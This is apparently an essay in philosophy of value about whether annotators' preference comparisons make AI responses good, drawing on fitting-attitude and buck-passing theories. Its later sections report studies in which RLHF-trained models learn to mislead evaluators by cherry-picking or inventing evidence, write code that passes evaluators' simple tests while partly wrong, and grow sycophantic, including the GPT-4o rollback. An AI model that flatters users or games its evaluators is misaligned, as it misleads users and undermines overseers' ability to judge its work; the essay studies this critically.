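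Lewis would deny that any gap remains between what is valuable and what we are disposed to value. In a passage quoted in Svavarsdóttir (2020), *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, he argues that people investigating what is valuable ignore the possibility that the two differ, and that his theory explains why, since on that theory "no such possibility exists". He asks anyone who disagrees for a detailed story about some specific thing that is a value although we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse. The rice answers supply such a story for ordinary labelling conditions, but one for ideal conditions is much harder to find.

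Svavarsdóttir gives the example of someone who cares about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this has great value. Similarly, an annotator might still prefer answers with tidy headings after an hour of careful study, while doubting that tidiness matters much. Lewis could reply that this annotator likes tidiness without valuing it. That reply may well save the theory, but it doesn't help reward modeling, because a preference comparison doesn't record whether the annotator endorses the preference.

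It is also unclear what makes some conditions ideal. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* raises the question of whether people's responses in favourable circumstances also settle which circumstances are favourable. If they don't, the theory relies on something beyond people's responses, and is no longer as metaphysically modest as it was supposed to be. A small version of this problem arises in annotation. A developer who thinks that rested annotators judge better than tired ones could ask the annotators to vote on it, but would have to decide whether they should be rested when they vote. In practice, the developer relies on the obvious fact that tired people miss things that matter. This is a good reason to schedule breaks, but it uses the idea of things mattering, which a dispositional theory is meant to explain.

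People might disagree even in ideal conditions, a problem Egan (2012) calls nonconvergence in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. Two food scientists could agree about the toxin and still disagree about whether an alarming tone makes a warning worse. A dispositional theorist could say that value differs between the scientists, or that there is no fact about which warning is better. A pooled reward score would fall between the two opinions and may match neither scientist's disposition. Fitting-attitude theorists can add that one of the scientists may be giving tone too much weight.

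The two theories can overlap. According to the current encyclopedia entry, a fitting-attitude theory can be a form of subjectivism if its proponents explain fittingness in psychological terms. They might say that the good is what it is rational to value, and then define rationality without normative words. Someone who wants a reward score to measure merit could take this route, but would still have to say which people in which conditions settle what is rational. People labelling data in an ordinary project are not plausible candidates.

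### Passing the buck

Philosophers distinguish two theses in Scanlon's buck-passing account: the positive thesis that to be good is to have other properties that give reasons, and the negative thesis that goodness itself gives no reason. Suikkanen illustrates the negative thesis with a holiday resort that has a quiet hotel, clean beaches, warm weather and well-regarded restaurants. After listing these features as reasons to value the resort, it makes little sense to add that one should also value it because it is good.

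The two theses are logically independent. Goodness might give no reasons and still be something other than having reason-giving properties, or it might consist in having such properties and still give a reason of a secondary kind. Several philosophers now prefer the second option. They hold that goodness is a reason to value something but adds no weight to the reasons those properties already give.

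By the test McHugh and Way give in *Fittingness First*, a consideration adds weight to some reasons only if there could be opposing reasons that the original ones outweigh with its help but not without it. The short answer is true and its warning is hard to miss, but an anxious user may find it brusque. If truth and clarity outweigh brusqueness, they do so without help from the fact that the answer is better. If they don't, the answer isn't better, so there is no such fact to help them.

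A reward score can show that one response is rated better than another, but not why. Suppose a short answer scores 1.2 and a long one 0.3. The scores don't show whether truth, brevity or tone made the difference. The training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely regardless of the reasons for their scores. Training will therefore tend to produce answers with whatever qualities usually earn higher scores, whether that is truth or confidence.

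On the negative thesis, a high score is not a further reason to prefer a response. An engineer who has found an answer true, clear and kind gains no additional reason to prefer it by learning that it scored well. For someone who hasn't checked the answer, the score can still be a good reason to believe that it is better.

McHugh and Way imagine that Jane, who is reliable, says that Jill is admirable. They argue that Jane's statement is a reason to believe that Jill is admirable, but not itself a reason to admire her. Someone who forms that belief can then sensibly admire Jill. Similarly, a high score from a reliable reward model is a reason to believe that a response is good, but not itself a reason to prefer it. Training a system on these scores is like paying people whenever Jane praises them, which works only as long as Jane remains a good judge of people who are now trying to win her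 praise.

The negative thesis is compatible with expressing a judgment of value as a number. Suikkanen describes being better as having properties that give stronger reasons, and a number could represent how much stronger they are. The thesis is also compatible with the reward model using the features of a response. The network computes the score from the text, so some features must affect it. Whether anyone can work out from the comparisons which features mattered to the annotators, and how much, is a separate problem.

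A reward score does lose some information, however. Rowland (2018), in *The Normative and the Evaluative*, distinguishes being good to some extent, which requires only some reason for a favourable attitude, from being good overall, which requires sufficient reason. Being best requires more reason than there is for any alternative. In one of Rowland's examples, an education policy is good to some extent because it makes children more productive, but not good overall, because they learn things they shouldn't and miss things they should learn. The long answer about the rice is likewise good to some extent, because it is kind, but its score combines the kindness with everything else. Reward scores also have no natural zero, so no score marks the point above which a response counts as good overall.

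How much the missing reasons matter depends on why someone wants the verdict. Svavarsdóttir imagines an oracle that reveals what has value. People who only want the correct answer would welcome it, but people who want to think the question through would not, just as someone starting a thriller would not want to be told who the killer is. A developer sorting ten thousand responses would probably be happy with an oracle, but someone deciding whether to give up a career to look after a parent may get very little from even a correct verdict.

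### Reasons first or fittingness first

Buck-passers explain merit in terms of reasons, so the short answer merits preference because there is sufficient reason to prefer it. McHugh and Way object that if a demon threatened to destroy the world unless everyone valued the demon, everyone would seem to have a reason to do so, but the threat would not make the demon worthy of being valued. They therefore treat fittingness as basic and use it to explain what reasons are.

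The explanation starts from standards for attitudes. A belief is fitting if it is true, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. Good reasoning leads from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes, other things being equal, much as a valid argument leads from truths to truths. The reasoner must also be able to respond to the fact that the reasoning does this, rather than reach a fitting attitude by luck. A reason is then a premise of good reasoning. For example, a sculpture's elegance is a reason to admire it because going from believing that the sculpture is elegant to admiring it is good reasoning.

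The condition about luck applies to annotators. An annotator who thinks the shorter answer is always the accurate one will choose the short answer about the rice, which does merit preference, but would also have chosen it if it had been false. In McHugh and Way's terms, this annotator has not reasoned competently, even though the comparison they record is the same as a toxicologist's.

Rowland defends the opposite order, taking reasons as the basic normative notion. On this view, there is no reason to admire a threatening demon for its own sake, so the demon is not a counterexample. Rowland also argues that reasons for beliefs and reasons for favourable attitudes involve the same relation of support. Critics of the fittingness-first view add that they have no independent grasp of fittingness, so explaining value in terms of it tells them little.

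The two sides are closer than this suggests, because, as Rowland points out, someone could explain goodness in terms of reasons and then reasons in terms of fittingness. The choice between them might affect how a developer words the task. A developer who puts reasons first might naturally ask, "What counts for and against each response?", while one who starts with fittingness might ask, "Which response deserves to be preferred?" Either way, a sincere annotator can answer wrongly, and the fact that many annotators choose a response doesn't make it merit preference.

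### Good answers and good assistants

People often call something good of its kind, such as a good knife or a good tennis player. The philosopher Peter Geach argued that this is the only sort of goodness that makes sense. Judith Jarvis Thomson allowed that things can also be good for someone or for some use, such as making cheesecake. But she writes that we can at best suppose someone is "a philosopher making a joke" if he insists that something is "just plain" good.

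Fitting-attitude theorists reply that they can make sense of plain goodness as what it is fitting for anyone to value. They also have an account of goodness of a kind. On McHugh and Way's version, something is a good knife if it is fitting for anyone who can fittingly want a knife to value it on that account. They call this formulation rough, and it does need refining. If it were never fitting for anyone to want a phishing email, every phishing email would count as a good one, because the condition would apply to nobody and so be trivially met. Suikkanen avoids this problem with a version on which a good knife has properties, such as sharpness, that give reasons to prefer it to other knives when we consider only what knives are for. On this version, a good phishing email is one that fools people.

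Annotators who say which of two responses is better are probably judging goodness of a kind, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, meaning how good each response is as the kind of thing it is. If two essays promote a quack cure for cancer and one is much better argued, an annotator can rightly prefer it as an essay while wishing the system had written neither. A reward score fitted to such choices estimates how good a response is as an answer to its prompt, not how good it is that the system gave that answer.

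The result also depends on which kind the annotator has in mind. Suppose a student asks an AI system to write their history homework. A finished essay is the better answer to the request, but a good tutor might offer an outline and some questions. One annotator may compare the two responses as essays, another as replies to a request, and a third as the behaviour of an assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to align AI systems with the ideal of a good assistant would call for the third comparison, but an instruction to choose "the better response" doesn't specify which one to make.

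This makes the case for reward scores more modest and, I should think, easier to defend.

A developer can claim that the score measures how good a response is as an answer. Annotators can provide evidence of this without settling what is good in general. The developer then needs a further argument that a system that gives good answers is a good system.

Fitting-attitude theorists can also explain why an annotator's preference might bear on what is good for someone else. On McHugh and Way's account, something is good for a person if, because it is fitting to care about that person, it is fitting for anyone who can fittingly care about them to value that thing. Annotators who keep the user's interests in mind are trying to form this sort of preference.

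### Circular definitions

In 1939, W. D. Ross objected that defining the good as what is worthy of admiration is circular. He argued that admiring something involves thinking it good, so the definition amounts to saying that the good is what is worthy of being thought good. Ewing replied that admiration requires only thoughts about a thing's ordinary features, such as a person's courage in a fire, and not the thought that these features make it good.

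Even if Ewing is right, someone still has to explain, without mentioning goodness, what makes admiration a favourable attitude and puzzlement a neutral one. David Wiggins accepted the circularity but thought the account could still be informative, because it shows how values and human sentiments are connected. Others give up on defining goodness in general and keep the account only for values like being funny or shameful, where the attitude seems easier to describe without mentioning the value.

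A developer creates Ross's circle by asking annotators to choose the better response, because the "preference" in the data is then a judgment that one response is better. Saying that the better response merits this preference amounts to saying that it merits being judged better, which is true but uninformative. The developer could avoid the circle by asking which response annotators would rather receive, since people can answer that without thinking about which is better. But their answers will then reflect a good deal of liking that has nothing to do with merit.

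Circularity is a fault in a definition, so Ross's objection matters if someone hopes that preference comparisons will explain what being better consists in. But a developer who only wants to find out which response is better can use the comparisons as evidence without defining "better", just as judges at a dog show can pick out the best spaniel without a theory of goodness.

### Partial annotators

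Suppose your friend and a stranger are both drowning and you can save only one of them. Other things being equal, your friend's survival would be no better than the stranger's, but it seems fitting for you to prefer it. If so, a preference can be fitting even when neither outcome is better. Philosophers call this the partiality problem, and none of the proposed solutions has wide support.

Jonas Olson's solution is that friendship gives you a reason for the preference but doesn't make it fitting. Many people find that hard to believe, since your friend seems to merit your special concern. McHugh and Way offer another solution in their book *Getting Things Right*, which Howard examines in *Getting Attitudes Right*. They call a preference idiosyncratically fitting if it is fitting for one person but not for everyone. A neutral agent is someone for whom no preference between the two options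 is idiosyncratically fitting. The better option is the one it is fitting for a neutral agent to prefer.

Howard objects by imagining a world with only three people, Sam, Sarah and Steven, all of them friends with Sarah (Sarah included). It is fitting for each of them to prefer that Sarah rather than Steven escape some danger. Since this preference is fitting for everybody, it isn't idiosyncratic, and Sarah's escape counts as better merely because she is popular. But "a bias doesn't evaporate when everyone has it". McHugh and Way could require the preference to be fitting for all possible people, but Howard then imagines a Sarah so charismatic by nature that nobody could fail to be her friend. He thinks buck-passers have an easier time, because they can set aside reasons that depend on a person's own point of view, such as that she is *my* friend.

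Pooling annotators' choices is a rough version of McHugh and Way's solution. An annotator may prefer a list of local cafés that includes her brother's, and that preference may be fitting for her. Other annotators don't share it, so it has little effect on the score. But if all the annotators come from one country, they may all prefer the account of a border dispute that favours their side, and pooling won't remove that bias.

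Recruiting annotators from across the border would help with that dispute, but not with a partiality that all human beings share. Suppose two responses discuss a painful medical experiment on monkeys, and every annotator gives extra weight to the human patients because they are human. This may be fitting for us, but it does not follow that the response siding with the patients is better from an impartial point of view, and agreement among human annotators cannot settle whether it is.

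Most prompts don't raise this difficulty. Few annotators comparing explanations of compound interest have a friend or a country whose interests are at stake. And when the question is which answer is good for the user, the task requires concern for that user in particular.

### Choices as evidence of merit

The comparison with a dispositional theory may be unfair to annotators. A reward score does estimate a tendency to choose, but annotators may tend to choose true answers because they can see that the answers are true and that this counts in their favour. In that case, a prediction of their choices is indirectly an estimate of merit. Similarly, geography is not about beliefs, but a model trained to predict people's beliefs about geography would correctly place Paris in France, because most people's beliefs about Paris depend on where it is.

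Svavarsdóttir's description of how people find out what is valuable supports this view of annotation. They get clear about what a thing is like and see whether their emotional and motivational responses give them at least a vicarious experience of valuing it for its own sake. A careful annotator who reads two poems and finds one moving does much the same on a small scale. A fitting-attitude theorist who dismissed the annotator's choice as mere psychology would have to explain how anyone learns that a poem is good.

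An annotator who chose the long answer about the rice and then learned about the toxin would probably say they had made a mistake, not that their tastes had changed. This suggests they were trying to choose the answer that deserved to be preferred. By contrast, someone who prefers an ice-cream recipe because it contains pistachios has nothing to take back on learning that most people prefer vanilla.

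This is a convincing case for treating many choices as fallible evidence of merit, particularly when annotators can see the merits in the response. Most annotators can tell whether an explanation is clear or whether a poem rhymes as the user asked. But the reward model is fitted to the choices themselves, so a choice counts just as much when the annotator has overlooked the relevant merits. A fitting-attitude theorist could reasonably trust the score for the rhyming poem and distrust it for the rice example, where a microbiologist's opinion is better evidence than agreement among a hundred annotators who have never heard of the toxin.

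## Preferring a response for reasons that do not make it better

Annotators can choose a response that doesn't merit being chosen for reasons other than ignorance. They may do so because the choice earns money, or because the response flatters the user or sounds confident. Philosophers call a reason to favour something a reason of the wrong kind if it has no bearing on whether the thing is good. Of the annotator's three reasons, only the money is of the wrong kind.

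### The demon and the cup of mud

In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from one Roger Crisp published in 2000, an evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You seem to have an excellent reason to value the mud. If being valuable just means being something there is reason to value, the demon's threat has made the mud valuable, which is absurd. The demon could also threaten to kill you for valuing something good, such as a friendship. You might then lack sufficient reason to value the friendship, but it would be no less good.

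Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen named the problem in 2004, as Gertken and Kiesewetter note in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*. Buck-passers can't solve it by excluding reasons that have no bearing on whether a thing is good, since goodness is what they are trying to explain. They need another way to distinguish the demon's threat from a good reason to admire someone, such as that person's generosity.

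One proposal, which draws on the work of Derek Parfit, sorts reasons by what they are about. Generosity is a fact about the person you would admire, so it is an "object-given" reason. The threat is a fact about the benefits of being in the state of valuing mud, so it is "state-given". In *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, Nye gives a counterexample in which the demon threatens to harm your loved ones unless you admire *him*. The threat is now a fact about the person it gives you a reason to admire. Jonas Olson suggested excluding any reason that mentions the attitude itself. This excludes the threat, but also a good reason to admire Allan, who is modest and doesn't care whether anyone admires him. Lars Samuelsson's version excludes reasons that depend on the consequences of having the attitude. It handles both cases, but Nye thinks it misses others. If you took every reasonable precaution and still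 played a part in someone's death, you may have a reason to feel guilty whatever the guilt leads to, even though you did nothing blameworthy.

Other philosophers deny that the threat is a reason to value the mud at all. They say it is a reason to *want* to value it, or to visit a hypnotist who could make them value it. Gertken and Kiesewetter describe one of the main arguments for this view, which is that nobody can admire a demon for the reason that he will torture them otherwise. If a reason for an attitude must be something a person could base that attitude on, the threat isn't one, and the problem disappears. But this requirement excludes too much. In an example from Mark Schroeder, Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones, and there is a surprise party for him next door. This seems to be a reason for him to want to go there, but he can't want to go for that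 reason, because finding out about the party would ruin it. Many philosophers also find it hard to believe that a threat of death doesn't count in favour of valuing the mud.

McHugh and Way avoid the problem by taking fittingness as basic, since a threat doesn't make the mud worthy of being valued. Most people share this judgment, but Nye asks why a puppy's happiness makes it fitting to desire an outcome when a demon's threat does not. The natural answer is that the happiness makes the outcome better, but this is circular for a fitting-attitude theorist, who explains what is better by what it is fitting to desire.

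Philosophers have not settled on any of these solutions. This may not matter much for reward modeling, because everyone in the debate accepts that the threat doesn't change how good the mud is, even though they disagree about why.

### Paid to choose

Payment per comparison gives annotators a reason to hurry. If a project also pays a bonus for agreeing with the majority, an annotator who knows about the toxin but expects most of the others to fall for the long answer about the rice has a financial reason to choose it. The bonus doesn't make that answer better, just as the threat doesn't make the mud better.

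The annotator's position is simpler than that of the demon's victim, though. The demon demands that the victim actually value the mud, while an employer sees only which answer the annotator clicks. The bonus is a reason to report preferring the long answer, which the annotator can do without preferring it. So even a philosopher who thinks the threat is a genuine reason to value the mud can deny that the bonus is a reason to prefer the long answer.

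Pay can also affect how sure people say they are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge whether computer programs were correct and to state their confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. An incorrect one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and any verdict at 50% earned $2. Someone guessing at random would earn an average of $5 by claiming 100% confidence, $3 by claiming 75%, and only $2 by admitting that they didn't know. Claiming certainty pays best on average however unsure the evaluator is. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

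These people were judging correctness rather than comparing responses, but a project that asked annotators *how much* better one response was could easily create the same incentive. A better pay scheme would remove that incentive, and the developer doesn't need a theory of value to design one.

### Swayed by flattery, length and confidence

Someone who values the mud because of a threat knows that it is worthless, whereas an annotator who picks a confident answer usually thinks it is the better one. The annotator may mistake confidence for evidence of knowledge. Or the tone may sway them without their noticing, so that it causes their choice without being their reason for it. The mud is a problem for fitting-attitude theorists only because the threat looks like such a good reason to value it. They have no special difficulty with the annotator, because they can say that the preference was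 a mistake and the response didn't merit it.

Confidence, length and agreement can also make a response better. A confident tone suits an answer that is certainly right, a user who asks for every country in Africa needs a long list, and a response should agree with a user who says that Paris is in France. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) therefore defines sycophancy as seeking human approval "in unwanted ways".

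"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether workers preferred responses that agreed with the user, using the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. These features correctly predicted which response the worker had chosen in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Being more truthful also made a response more likely to be chosen. The analysis can separate agreement from truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could tell what was true, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may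 have come from responses that agreed with users who were right.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty by using 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asks for a comment. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a convincing defence of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it favoured the defence 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

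The workers were not the users who held these misconceptions, so the false answers weren't flattering them. The researchers had used a reward model to pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts, which made it unusually persuasive. Workers who chose a false answer presumably believed it, so their choices were errors of fact, like choosing the long answer about the rice.

RLHF can make such errors more common. Wen and colleagues used it to train a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They gave 35 freelance evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The evaluators approved the model's answers more often after RLHF than before, by 6 or 9 percentage points depending on the reward model, although the answers were barely more accurate. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose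 from 41.0% to 65.1%. The language model had learned to cherry-pick evidence or make it up.

In a similar experiment with computer programs, a model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator tried despite being partly wrong. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

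Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the general problem in 2022 under the name "reward model overoptimization". It occurs when a developer trains a system so hard against an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stops improving or falls. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a language model gave longer, worse answers after being trained against a reward model built from upvotes on the question site StackExchange.

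But more optimization doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 against the same reward model with reinforcement learning, its responses repeated users' mistakes more often.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the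 changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable responses. It calls this an early assessment, so the ratings may be less to blame than is usually assumed.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that point, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

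These users liked the responses. Nobody had paid or threatened them to press the thumbs-up button, so their ratings are unlike valuing the mud. If a reader's liking a response were enough to make it good, OpenAI would have had much less reason to apologize. It compared the update's behaviour with its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, and concluded that the behaviour fell short.

### Measuring bias in 2026

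Recent reward models still respond to the same features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, one of which led a public ranking. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, it favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Putting these words before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

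The effect of length differed between reward models. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems with correct solutions that were either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). The oldest model chose the correct solution no more often than chance when it was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses and seem to have overcorrected.

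It is less clear whether annotators are the source of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices: Anthropic's 2022 data; Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. An automated grader judged whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

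| Users' claims | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only slightly preferred agreeable responses, and in all three datasets the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Much of that preference was for responses that agreed with users who were right. The bottom row is more worrying. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly preferred responses that endorsed bad moral claims, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred responses that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick a personal favourite, whereas a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values.

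Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in finished systems. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models learned from example answers, and by the end of that stage their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

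This is good evidence about where those three models' sycophancy came from. It doesn't show that reward models are free of a bias towards sycophancy, because a reward model can favour wrong agreement without adding much sycophancy to a system that already agrees too readily. It also doesn't rule out OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, since users' thumbs-up ratings may reward flattery more than the preference data for these three models did.

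### What removing a bias presupposes

Because Fein and colleagues know which maths solutions are correct, they can show that the newer reward models penalise padding too heavily. They require of a reward model only that length make no difference to the score when correctness is the same. For confidence, they rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong answer, then a direct wrong one. These standards are sensible, but the researchers chose them rather than deriving them from people's comparisons.

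Other lists of biases are more debatable. The benchmark JudgeBiasBench, which *BiasReducer* (2026) uses, covers seven "superficial" influences: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. But people often want concrete advice, and beauty matters a good deal in a poem. The benchmark is presumably meant for cases where these qualities disguise a worse answer. *BiasReducer* describes length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses "independent of response quality", so applying the description requires a view about quality.

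Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a spurious feature more exactly, as one that makes no difference to the expected "true reward" (how good the response really is), given the prompt and all the response's other features. Comparisons don't reveal the true reward. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and "a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a structurally relevant one". If annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time, one developer may interpret this as a bias and another as evidence that people value thoroughness.

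Suppose a developer finds that annotators prefer both true responses and long ones, and removes only the effect of length from the scores. The comparisons record both preferences in the same way, so the developer must have some other reason to treat them differently. If a response were good because annotators prefer it, its length would help make it good, and removing the effect of length would make the score less accurate. Developers who make such corrections are treating annotators' preferences as evidence of quality that is sometimes misleading.

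This argument applies to a correction for length only when the annotators themselves favoured length. If a reward model scores length more highly than the annotators' choices warrant, the developer can discover this by checking its predictions against those choices, without taking a view on whether length is good.

Corrections can also cause problems that we need further value judgments to recognize. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting points for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. The overconfidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur without the penalty.

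Researchers usually test a correction for bias on a fixed set of responses, but a trained system writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from the fixed set can distinguish a correction that worked from one that overshot or moved the bias to another feature, even if the testers know how good every response in the set is. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend looking at what the trained system writes and tracking its length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together, which means that someone has to decide in advance what to track.

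*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which keeps the system as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce without letting sycophancy rise above its level before RLHF. Here too, someone has to define sycophancy and explain why the earlier level is acceptable. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy comes from earlier stages, this remedy would leave most of it in place.

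### More considered preferences

A defender of the preference-satisfaction account can accept all this and reply that the developer's other ground also consists of preferences. People who click on a flattering answer may, when they think about it, also want an assistant that tells them the truth. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that truthfulness is what people most often ask of AI. By removing the effect of flattery, the developer would put people's considered preferences ahead of their hasty ones. OpenAI responded to the rollback in roughly this way in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

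The reply works well for length. An annotator who chose the long response for its thoroughness would probably change their mind if told that it contains nothing the short one lacks, so a developer who removes the effect of padding is doing what the annotator would want.

More careful judgments may not be enough in practice. Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments from evaluators who were told to do their best and had no time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Training a system against either one raised the share of its wrong answers that people approved by about 24 percentage points. This shows that training against a reward model learned from unhurried judgments can still make a system more misleading. The people judging the trained system's answers had only three minutes, though, so people with more time might not have believed its arguments.

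The developer also has to decide which preferences are the considered ones. Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Alignment's annotators have opposite preferences about bad moral claims. If the developer trusts the annotators because they don't reward such claims, the developer has already judged the claims to be bad. A better reason to trust the annotators is how the project collected their choices, for instance that it made them stop and think. That reason doesn't depend on the answers they gave, but the developer still needs some reason to believe that reflection improves people's moral preferences.

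OpenAI's own plans go beyond long-term satisfaction, which is still a measure of what people like. A user could stay happy for years with an assistant that praises every poem they write. In its longer account, OpenAI says it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and it promises to block a launch over problems such as deception even when users in tests like the new model. OpenAI may believe that users would want this on reflection, but its promise doesn't depend on finding out whether they do.

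The practice of correcting biases counts against the view that annotators' actual preferences make a response good, but an informed-preference theorist can accept it. For length and factual errors, that theorist and a fitting-attitude theorist will nearly always want the same corrections.

They are more likely to disagree about someone who wants flattery even on reflection, like the user who knows about the toxin and still prefers the compliments. A developer could satisfy both by offering a separate setting for encouragement, and OpenAI planned to let users choose between several personalities. But if the developer pools the thumbs-up of a novelist who wants only praise with everyone else's ratings, the assistant may also learn to praise novelists who want to know what is wrong with their drafts.

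## Whether comparisons alone can reveal the reasons behind them

A developer has to find out that flattery influenced the annotators before they can correct reward scores for it. The comparisons record what annotators chose but not why. The developer has to make three inferences to get from those choices to how good a response is.

The developer first infers which features of the responses moved the annotators. This requires comparisons in which the features vary separately, and an assumption about how annotators make mistakes. The developer then has to infer normative reasons from these motivating reasons, which requires a judgment about which features really count in a response's favour, and how much. Inferring value from normative reasons requires a theory of how the two are connected, such as the buck-passing account.

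### Explaining choices by properties

Economists usually explain a person's choices by saying which options that person prefers. Dietrich and List argue in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) that this explains very little. Someone who asks why you became a teacher instead of a banker won't learn much from hearing that you preferred teaching. Dietrich and List treat each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to the person choosing. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low-fat and ignore whether its label has an odd number of letters.

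The basic theory, from Dietrich and List's *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), describes a person by a set of motivating reasons and a weighing relation. The motivating reasons are the properties that can affect the person's preferences at a given time, and the weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. The person prefers option *x* to option *y* exactly when the weighing relation ranks the motivating properties of *x* above those of *y*.

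In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give the example of someone choosing a cake. Their weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > {neither}

If both properties motivate this person, they prefer a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If only sweetness motivates them today, they prefer the sweet one, although their weighing relation hasn't changed. Similarly, an annotator who normally puts accuracy before kindness may choose the kinder response at the end of a long shift because they have stopped checking facts.

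The theory rests on two axioms. The first is that a person is indifferent between two options with the same motivating properties. The second is that a person's preference between two options stays the same when they start to be motivated by a property that neither option has. For example, someone who starts to care about Bordeaux wine doesn't change their mind about two restaurants that serve no wine. Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical condition on which properties can motivate a person together, someone's preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates them all.

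An explanation of this kind can predict choices between new options. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, Bonnie always takes the largest fruit in the basket. If she chose a big banana over a small apple, she should also choose a big mango over a small plum, even if she has never seen either. A preference ranking that covers only apples and bananas can't predict that choice. Developers hope a reward model can make similar predictions, since it has to score responses that nobody has compared.

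The prediction is right only if size explains Bonnie's choices in the new basket too. Dietrich and List warn that choices that never involved luxury goods can't show how the presence of such goods would change what a person cares about. Comparisons of recipes may likewise reveal little about what annotators would want from an answer about cancer.

The theory also needs a list of properties that might matter. If the list includes "being this option on this occasion", the theory can fit any choices and explains none of them. Developers don't normally give a reward model a list of properties, so the network can use anything in the text that helps it predict choices.

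### Red cups and blue cups

Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and coffee always comes in red cups and tea in blue ones. A theory that says you care only about the colour of the cup would predict all your choices correctly. Schwarz gives this example in the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons* and asks what makes taste rather than colour the property that matters. He suggests that Dietrich and List could define the relevant properties as those that are the person's reasons. But then they couldn't use the properties to explain what a reason is, and would have to take reasons as basic.

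The same thing happens to AI systems. In the video game CoinRun, the coin that the player has to collect is always on the right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that a system trained on the game can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

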